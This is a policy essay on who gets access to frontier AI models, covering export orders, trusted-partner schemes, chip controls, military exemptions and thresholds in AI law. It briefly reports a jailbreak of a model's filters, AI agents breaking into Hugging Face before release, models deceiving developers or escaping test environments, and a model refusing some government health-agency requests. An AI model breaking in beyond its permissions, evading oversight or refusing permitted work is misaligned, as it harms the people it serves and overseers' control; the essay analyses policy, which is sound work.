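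People without access can still benefit from the work of those who have it. Poland's national computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, a Latvian company whose inexpensive routers are common in poorer countries. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they blocked attacks it had observed. Anyone who owns an affected router, in any country, can install the fixes. This is how differential access should work, with one capable defender protecting many others. It works best for widely used products whose makers still issue updates, and it doesn't help with a badly configured network, software that a ministry commissioned for itself, or a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

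### Pathogens

A patch can protect a computer before anyone attacks it, but scientists usually cannot develop a vaccine until they know which pathogen they are facing. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. That would be much faster than in 2020, but the 100 days begin after the outbreak, so four extra months with a better AI model would not let vaccine researchers finish before an attacker started.

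Defenders could use a head start for general preparation, such as better screening of DNA orders, drugs that work against whole families of viruses, faster tests, and vaccine designs that others can adapt quickly. Most of this work takes years, so a lead of a few months would cover only a small part of it. AISI's estimate may not apply to biology, since AISI measured only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. This shows that its safeguards are weaker, but not how much it could help someone make a pathogen.

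Selective access to biological models therefore needs a different justification. It lets researchers work on ordinary diseases and delays the day when anybody can get the same help. Neither benefit depends on defenders finishing before attackers catch up.

### Measurements that would help

The most direct test of a head start would be to give each new open model the old, unpatched versions of programs in which Mythos found flaws, and count how many of those flaws it finds. If open models found most of them within six months, the early fixes would have closed real opportunities for attackers. If they found few after two years, defenders would have had plenty of time and less reason to overwhelm the maintainers. A model might have learned about published flaws in training, so the test would need flaws whose details were still secret, which Anthropic's ledger could provide. For each finding,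 Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing but lets outsiders check later that the details haven't changed. An institute such as AISI could run the test confidentially and publish only the totals.

Researchers should also count protected machines rather than patches. They can already scan the internet for servers that run outdated software, and could report separately on hospitals, utilities and poorer countries. The share of servers in each group that had been updated by the time a working exploit appeared would show who benefits from a fix.

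A tester could measure how much refusals hinder security work by giving the same few hundred real security jobs to the public American models, each tier of the trusted-access schemes and the best open models, all with their normal safeguards on. If the open models completed more of the work than the public American ones, the complaints about refusals would be justified, at least for the kinds of job tested.

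OpenAI can't train every small utility eligible for its subsidy at once, so it could choose at random which go first and compare them with those still waiting. This experiment would be difficult because break-ins are rare. If, hypothetically, 4% of utilities suffered a serious break-in each year and access halved that rate, the experiment would need about 1,140 utilities in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a smaller trial, the same hired testers could attack both groups and record how far they got.

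## Access decided by nationality and alliance

Nationality is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on how a person behaves. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to Fable or Mythos. The order applied worldwide "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It covered a German at a bank in Frankfurt, a German on a work visa in Chicago, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

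### Three weeks in June

The order was aimed only at foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all its customers that evening. The models stayed disabled for the next two weeks.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, The Straits Times reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a way round Fable's filters. Anthropic thought the report showed very little. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said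 the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had given Moussouris the report, and many of the signatories' firms presumably wanted the models back, but the government published no evidence of its own. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable and approved its release only days earlier.

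On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos, but not Fable, to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies among them. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month. The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. In practice, access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality, so a German engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos while an American at an unapproved one could not.

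The same day, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of officially approved partners, as the government had requested. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the Amazon technique, and government researchers had tested it. The company also promised to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with officials on future releases. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

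### The government's case

The government's strongest defence is that it had to act quickly and had few other ways to do so. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem, and the models were off within hours. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* relays that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said he hoped the company would fix the fault and put Fable back on general release, and that is roughly what happened.

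Congress had given no agency a general power to recall an AI model, and the government had not yet set up its new framework for testing models. According to Bove, Politico reported that Amodei had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Two days before the letter, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, though it wanted a transparent process set out in law. When it released Fable, it had also warned that somebody would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually, so officials had reason to take reports of one seriously.

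Lutnick based the order on nationality because the export law available to him mainly concerns foreigners. This made the order odd, because if the bypass was dangerous, an American criminal could have used it just as a Russian spy could. Nobody in the government claimed that Americans were safe with Fable.

Even that law may not have authorized Lutnick's order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence that Lutnick cited applies only to particular countries, while his order covered every country. An Anthropic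 customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

An order limited to China and Russia would have been easier to defend legally but would probably have achieved nothing, because people in China were already using Claude through resellers and false accounts. A worldwide rule is at least meant to block access through third countries.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to settle such questions in advance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the process in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Agencies had 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access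 for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. After that, the developer releases it to "trusted partners" chosen jointly with the government, which may include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause didn't prevent Lutnick from requiring a licence in his letter, because he relied on a 2018 export law instead of the order. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days. Trump withdrew it in May because of concern that the delay would slow American companies in their competition with China, according to Ferren and Nguyen in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*.

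Ferren sees the order as an attempt to give defenders a head start, but he doubts they will use it well, partly because the federal government has cut the staff who might coordinate the patching. Nguyen thinks the hardest part is deciding which models to cover. A model that looks unremarkable in a test may become a powerful hacking tool once somebody connects it to other software, but if the definition is too broad, the few people who can do the testing will run out of time.

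The NSA also decides which models are dangerous enough to review, and it wants those same models for its own work. The ministry that licensed Pirbright had a similar conflict of interest.

The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still secret, as did Conner (2026) on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports strong demand in corporate America for a place among the trusted partners, and widespread confusion about the programme.

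It is also unclear how voluntary the system is. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI need government approval for the partner lists of their access schemes. The White House says participation is voluntary. But a developer that declined would know that Commerce could send it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

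A reasonable argument for keeping the hacking test secret is that developers might otherwise train their models to score just below the threshold. That argument doesn't apply to the criteria for partners. A water company that is denied access can't improve its security to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials turned it down for weak security, foreign ownership or political reasons.

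### The British testers

Britain is one of America's closest allies in intelligence, and its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release. But the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on 1 September. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

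Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports a senior American official's explanation that the government wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models. He said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September, so either the policy was newer than he suggested or officials did not apply it consistently.

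On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not give a full list, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the change. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

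American officials had a sensible reason for wanting to go first, since an unreleased model is more likely to leak when more organisations have it. But the British institute was looking for faults in the models, and it could not do so without access. Nothing about Britain's loyalty or the institute's security is known to have changed between June and October. The institute seems to have lost access because of a decision in Washington and regained it by persuasion, so even a very close alliance did not guarantee access.

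### Sorting countries for chips

The United States has more experience deciding which countries can buy chips. In October 2022 it barred the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed just within the limits, and the government barred their sale to China a year later.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted the whole world into three groups.

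| Group | Examples | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Few limits on buying |
| Most other countries | Poland, Israel, India, Brazil | A national quota, equal to about 50,000 H100s over three years, with larger amounts for approved companies |
| Countries under American arms embargoes | China, Russia, Iran | Sales mostly forbidden |

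Orrick, another law firm, called the quotas unprecedented in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, with an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. It did not cover open weights, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The United States could hardly have stopped exports of weights that anyone could download, but the omission meant that the rule controlled only weights that developers were already trying to keep private.

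Poland was in the middle group, along with Portugal, although it was a NATO member, and the Polish government protested. At least some useful defenders were in middle-group countries, including the Polish team that later helped secure MikroTik's routers. American chip makers also lobbied against the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

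The controls on China remained, but with many changes. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China and elsewhere. On the same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue.

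Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, because the people involved do not report them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made one of the more careful estimates. It put the number smuggled into China in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range would be enough for several of the largest training clusters of the time, and the bottom for perhaps one modest cluster. Chips clearly got past the controls, but the range is so wide that it is hard to say how badly the controls failed.

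Chinese developers felt the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek nevertheless trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American ones, on about 2,000 of the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China. It managed this partly by finding more efficient methods, which it published. The shortage may have encouraged that work, though DeepSeek would have had reason to save money anyway.

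### Nationality as a proxy for risk

Nationality is a fairly good guide to which government can give a holder orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A company in Shanghai may have entirely peaceful plans for a model and still have to hand it over. This is a reason to keep weights and large numbers of chips out of China that does not depend on what the buyer intends. (The American government can put pressure on its own companies too, as Anthropic discovered.)

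Nationality is a much worse guide to individual users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 100 million foreign users, of whom 1,000 work for hostile intelligence services. Excluding all foreigners would shut out about 100,000 harmless people for each spy. If nine in ten of the spies had registered as Americans, the exclusion would stop only 100 of them and shut out about a million harmless people for each. Spies would also be more likely than other foreigners to register falsely, because intelligence services can obtain American identities more easily than ordinary users can and have far more reason to.

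Many citizens have also betrayed secrets or misused dangerous materials. Aldrich Ames and Bruce Ivins were both Americans. A rule that admitted every American and no foreigner would have let both of them in and shut out the British testers who had spent weeks looking for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards.

Officials appear to have reached a similar view in June, when they exempted the foreign staff of trusted partners. They accepted that they could learn more about a particular German engineer from his employer's checks than from his passport. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider controls for assessing users' nationality. If developers have to identify their users anyway, they could also ask about employers and security, and would learn more from those answers than from nationality.

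Nationality works best as a criterion for access when the holder would have physical control of something their government could seize, and that government is hostile. The chip controls on China meet both conditions, while a ban on remote use by a Canadian in California meets neither.

### How much time denial buys

Denying access in June gave Anthropic nearly three weeks, which was enough time to train its new filter. The short interruption was worthwhile if the technique was dangerous. But if Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things without any bypass, the interruption barely hindered attackers, because they could have used GPT-5.5 instead.

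Chip controls should delay a rival for longer, but not indefinitely. Scher and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips could match the leader's present model in about two years without buying more chips, because the computation required would have fallen about ninefold. If it also tripled its supply of chips every year, it would need only about one year. The leader would have a better model by then, but the date when a rival becomes able to design a pathogen, for example, matters even if the rival never catches up.

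The best open models, most of them Chinese, trail by less than this in hacking, at 4 to 7 months. By the same threefold rule, with chip supplies held constant, a lag of that size would be expected if the leaders had only 1.4 to 1.9 times as many chips. The American leaders' advantage over Chinese developers is probably larger than that, so the Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways, such as better methods and copying American models.

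None of this shows that the controls failed, because nobody knows how far China would have advanced without them. There might have been no gap. Any time the controls gain is useful only if somebody uses it, and a state that also denies a capability to its allies leaves fewer people able to use that time.

### Galileo after GPS

The US military built and runs the satellite navigation system GPS. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a position could be wrong by up to 100 metres. European governments worried about relying on a service that another country's armed forces could degrade or switch off. In 2002 they decided to build their own, called Galileo, over American objections that its signals might interfere with the military use of GPS. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, after Europe had spent roughly €10 billion.

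Europe committed to building Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, even though the United States had never cut it off from GPS and had stopped blurring the signal two years earlier. It did so because the United States could still deny it access, and because it wanted industrial contracts and prestige. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make their signals compatible, and an ordinary phone now uses both systems to get a better position than it would from either alone.

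Allies have more reason to worry about AI, since some have lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski, the two British academics who wrote about the June order, note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. They also caution that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failures such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

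But few of those countries could copy what Europe did. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more, while the best AI model is out of date within a year. The cost of training a leading model has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller states to run models on their own computers, share facilities with neighbours, negotiate guarantees of access, and keep open-weight models in reserve.

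Denying access could defeat its own purpose by driving users to a reserve model. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American order that frightens a Portuguese ministry away from Claude may send it to Kimi or GLM. The ministry would then have a model that no foreign official could switch off, but it would have no American developer watching for misuse, and the testers found the safeguards on such models easy to get past. A second navigation system added reliability, whereas a second independent source of hacking ability adds another holder who can have an accident or lose the weights to thieves.

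China began looking for substitutes long before the chip controls. It set up a large state fund for its semiconductor industry in 2014 and built its own navigation system, BeiDou. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, even when those were worse, and in 2025 officials in Beijing discouraged them from buying some of the chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell. That October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He wanted to sell there and had reason to stress the loss, but the loss still suggests that a supplier can't count on getting its customers back when a ban ends.

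Denying access to China probably sped up something that would have happened anyway, but it may still be worthwhile if the delay is long enough. Denying access to allies is much less worthwhile, because the United States gains little time against countries that were not racing it and gives them a reason to depend on it less. A written guarantee of access, with notice before any withdrawal, would weaken that reason. It would also take away some of the speed that the American government valued in June, unless it included an exception for emergencies. Allies would then want to know who decides what counts as an emergency.

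## Exemptions, thresholds and competitor clauses in rules meant for everyone

Even when a rule is meant for everyone, its definitions can exclude some holders of dangerous capabilities. The EU AI Act places the same duties on every company that provides a highly capable model, but it doesn't cover armies, most work done before a model's release or, generally, models trained with less than a set amount of computation. Some promises in companies' own safety policies lapse if a rival behaves badly.

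### Armies and intelligence agencies

The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever uses them. The exclusion therefore covers a private contractor that builds targeting software as well as the army that buys it. If a police force later uses the same software against ordinary crime, the Act applies.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments may also choose not to apply it to their national security work, though they are still expected to respect international law and their own democratic institutions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, has a narrower exclusion, which leaves lawful activity by the federal government out of its definition of catastrophic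 risk.

European lawmakers had little choice about exempting national security, because the EU's treaties leave it to member states. Publishing a test report on a military system would reveal its weaknesses to an enemy, which is a fair reason to keep the report secret but doesn't justify having no safety duty at all. The Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from an intelligence agency, and an agency's AI hacking agents could escape a test environment as easily as a company's.

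The United States partly solved this problem for its nuclear weapons plants in 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which is independent of the Energy Department that runs the plants. The board's staff have security clearances and inspect the sites. The energy secretary may reject the board's recommendations but has to answer them, normally in public. A similar board could check how an intelligence agency contains its AI agents and protects its model weights without revealing whom the agency spies on. The military exclusion can justifiably exempt agencies from publicity, but it should not exempt them from all outside inspection.

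### Anthropic and the Pentagon

No general AI law covers the American military, so some of the most specific limits on its use of AI have come from a supplier's contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

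The government had accepted these limits before. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, who worked in the Trump White House, says that the Pentagon expanded the contract in July 2025 with basically the same restrictions. That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to drop them all and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

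| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, orders that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | At 3:47 p.m. President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth bars defence contractors from doing business with the company |
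| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court rules for the government, by two votes to one |

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and forced it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California judge found this threat hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company was a saboteur.

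Anthropic's reasons for keeping the limits concerned both Claude's competence and the company's values. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its purpose. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

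Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but refused to give a supplier a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends him by arguing that an army can't base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of something the army depends on. Officials feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. They pointed out that it had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

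The two courts reached different results largely because intent matters under one law but, as the appeals court read it, not under the other. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The California judge found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and held that the government had illegally punished the company for criticism. The Washington majority thought the government was reacting to the refused contract term, and held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. The dissenting judge would have required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

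The majority's reading is close to value-neutral, because it depends on what a supplier might do to a military system, regardless of what the supplier wants. Such a rule should apply to every supplier in the same position. In California, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, yet it designated only Anthropic. The government could reply that the other suppliers had accepted its terms and so had no contractual reason to object to an operation. That difference is real, but their models might also refuse a request unexpectedly.

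The California court's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

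### Whether a company may bind an elected government

Americans elected their president but did not elect Amodei. If the makers of radios, fuel and trucks each had a list of permitted wars, no army could function. But a company that declines to sell something is not governing anybody. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Ball, also thought that changing suppliers would have been normal, whereas the supply-risk label is usually for companies such as Huawei.

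A company should be free to refuse, and a government should be free to buy elsewhere, but neither freedom does much to protect the public. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns it did. A ban on mass surveillance that exists only in Anthropic's contract disappears when the Pentagon changes suppliers. A less scrupulous company could also use its contract to obstruct something that voters badly wanted.

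A legislature is better placed to set such limits. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress prohibit certain government uses of AI in general, then vote on exceptions for particular systems. Each exception would describe the system, its guardrails, who may use it, what they may use it for and how they may modify it. The process would be slow, and a Congress loyal to the president might approve whatever he asked for. But specific permissions would replace a general exemption for the state, and voters could find out who had approved them.

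### What developers do before release

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the company had released them. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be deployed internally first. Developers have good commercial reasons to do this, because a model that speeds up their research may be worth more to them in use than on sale.

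Most rules are much stricter once outsiders can use the model. Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that unclear definitions could let internal systems escape American and European rules altogether. They also object to assessments made at a single point in time, because a developer may keep changing an internal system after it has passed. Writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) likewise argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

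The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its explanatory passages adds that a developer's duties need not apply to a model it uses purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers some of what the Act leaves out. Signatories agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to protect its weights from insiders. But they don't have to send the EU's AI Office a full report on a model until around the time they put it on the market. A developer that never offered the model in Europe might not have to send any report.

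SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send a state office summaries of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law doesn't require them to get approval before using a model internally.

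The law probably would not have required a report of the break-in at Hugging Face. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents injured nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round the developer's controls, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. It also requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the law counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

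Some freedom before release is defensible, because a developer can't find out whether a model is dangerous without building and running it. That justifies testing the model in a sealed system, but not letting thousands of employees use it every day with internet access. A better rule would apply once a model shows a dangerous capability. For example, a developer that finds its model can carry out serious attacks would have a few days to tell a regulator and show that it can contain the model, and couldn't give it to more staff until it had done both. After the summer's break-ins, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases and greater visibility into internal deployments.

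### Computation, revenue and research spending

Legislators use thresholds to spare small developers, but this also leaves accidents by developers below the threshold outside the rule. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, though a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and applies its heaviest duties only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

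In their case for regulating companies, Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why even counting the computation is difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, 0.3 × 10²⁶ to generate artificial training data and 0.2 × 10²⁶ on a run that crashed. Depending on what counts, the total could be from 0.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁶, and the developer has a reason to choose a total below California's threshold. States could count differently, so the same model might be covered in one and exempt in another. Much of a model's ability may also come from the computation it uses to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

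A fixed threshold also stops covering older capabilities as they come to require less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model from 2026 with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2028, well below California's threshold, and with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029, which is below Europe's too. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial models would grow past both thresholds, and the rules would apply to companies that nobody was worried about.

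Revenue is easier to measure, and a revenue threshold keeps compliance costs in proportion. A cost of $1 million a year is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue but 10% of $10 million. But a developer can be dangerous before it has sold anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. A rule based on research spending would cover such a company, but it would still miss a small team that cheaply removes an open model's refusals, as Kevin Esvelt's did.

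| Trigger | Falls mainly on | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Anyone who trains a very large model, including companies that are no longer near the frontier | Small or efficient models, and models that think for a long time |
| Revenue | Established companies with many customers | A rich laboratory that sells nothing |
| Research spending | The five to ten American frontier developers | A cheap modification of somebody else's model, or a thief |

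Ball and Ramakrishnan see gathering evidence as one of the main purposes of early regulation. A spending trigger suits that purpose well because regulators can watch a handful of companies closely and learn from what they find. It is less suited to preventing harm, because a dangerous biological model can be cheap to build. Treating developers differently by size is defensible for duties such as writing public safety plans, but exempting a small developer whose model can demonstrably help make a pathogen would be a failure. A better rule would apply to any developer that spends above a set amount or whose model fails a test of dangerous capability, and an official would review both thresholds every year.

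That second trigger would work only if small developers knew what the test required. In August, the White House showed selected companies its unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the government to publish the framework.

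Large companies had other ways to learn what officials want. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test models with their safeguards reduced or switched off, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*. A company that has been through several reviews can plan a release around the next one. An open-weight developer has more to lose from surprises, because it can't correct the copies people have already made.

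Nobody has measured the resulting advantage. It may be small for now, because the framework is voluntary and few small companies can build a model that would need review. It would grow if investors or customers began to expect the government's approval. Officials could remove most of it by publishing the procedure, the deadlines and the grounds for a decision while keeping the test questions secret, as examination boards do.

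### Promises that depend on a rival

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

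Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Under the new version, which took effect on the day Amodei met Hegseth, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each promise to keep full safeguards unless the other releases an equally dangerous model without them. If both keep their safeguards, neither has an excuse to stop. But if A wrongly concludes that B has lowered its safeguards, A lowers its own. B now has a real reason to do the same, and once it does, A's mistaken conclusion looks correct. Each company has kept its promise, and neither promise requires them to restore their safeguards.

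OpenAI's extra condition would prevent this if both companies had adopted it and applied it honestly, because A and B can't each be more careful than the other. But a less careful third developer could still allow both to lower their safeguards. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, that A and B both have safeguards at level 8 when C, which has promised nothing, releases a model at level 3. A and B may now both drop to 4, so the least careful developer determines how far every company with this clause can lower its safeguards.

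A promise to pause only with a significant lead fails in another way. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B, needs ten months to make its next model safe, and considers a lead significant only if it is at least two months. A can pause for four months before the promise lapses, which leaves six months of safety work undone. B never has to pause because it is behind. If the two are level, neither has to pause, although developers are most likely to neglect caution in a close race.

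The companies have a reasonable argument for competitor clauses. A pause by one developer may leave less careful ones in the lead, and a rival's release can make a company's refusals pointless. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model less likely to escape or be stolen.

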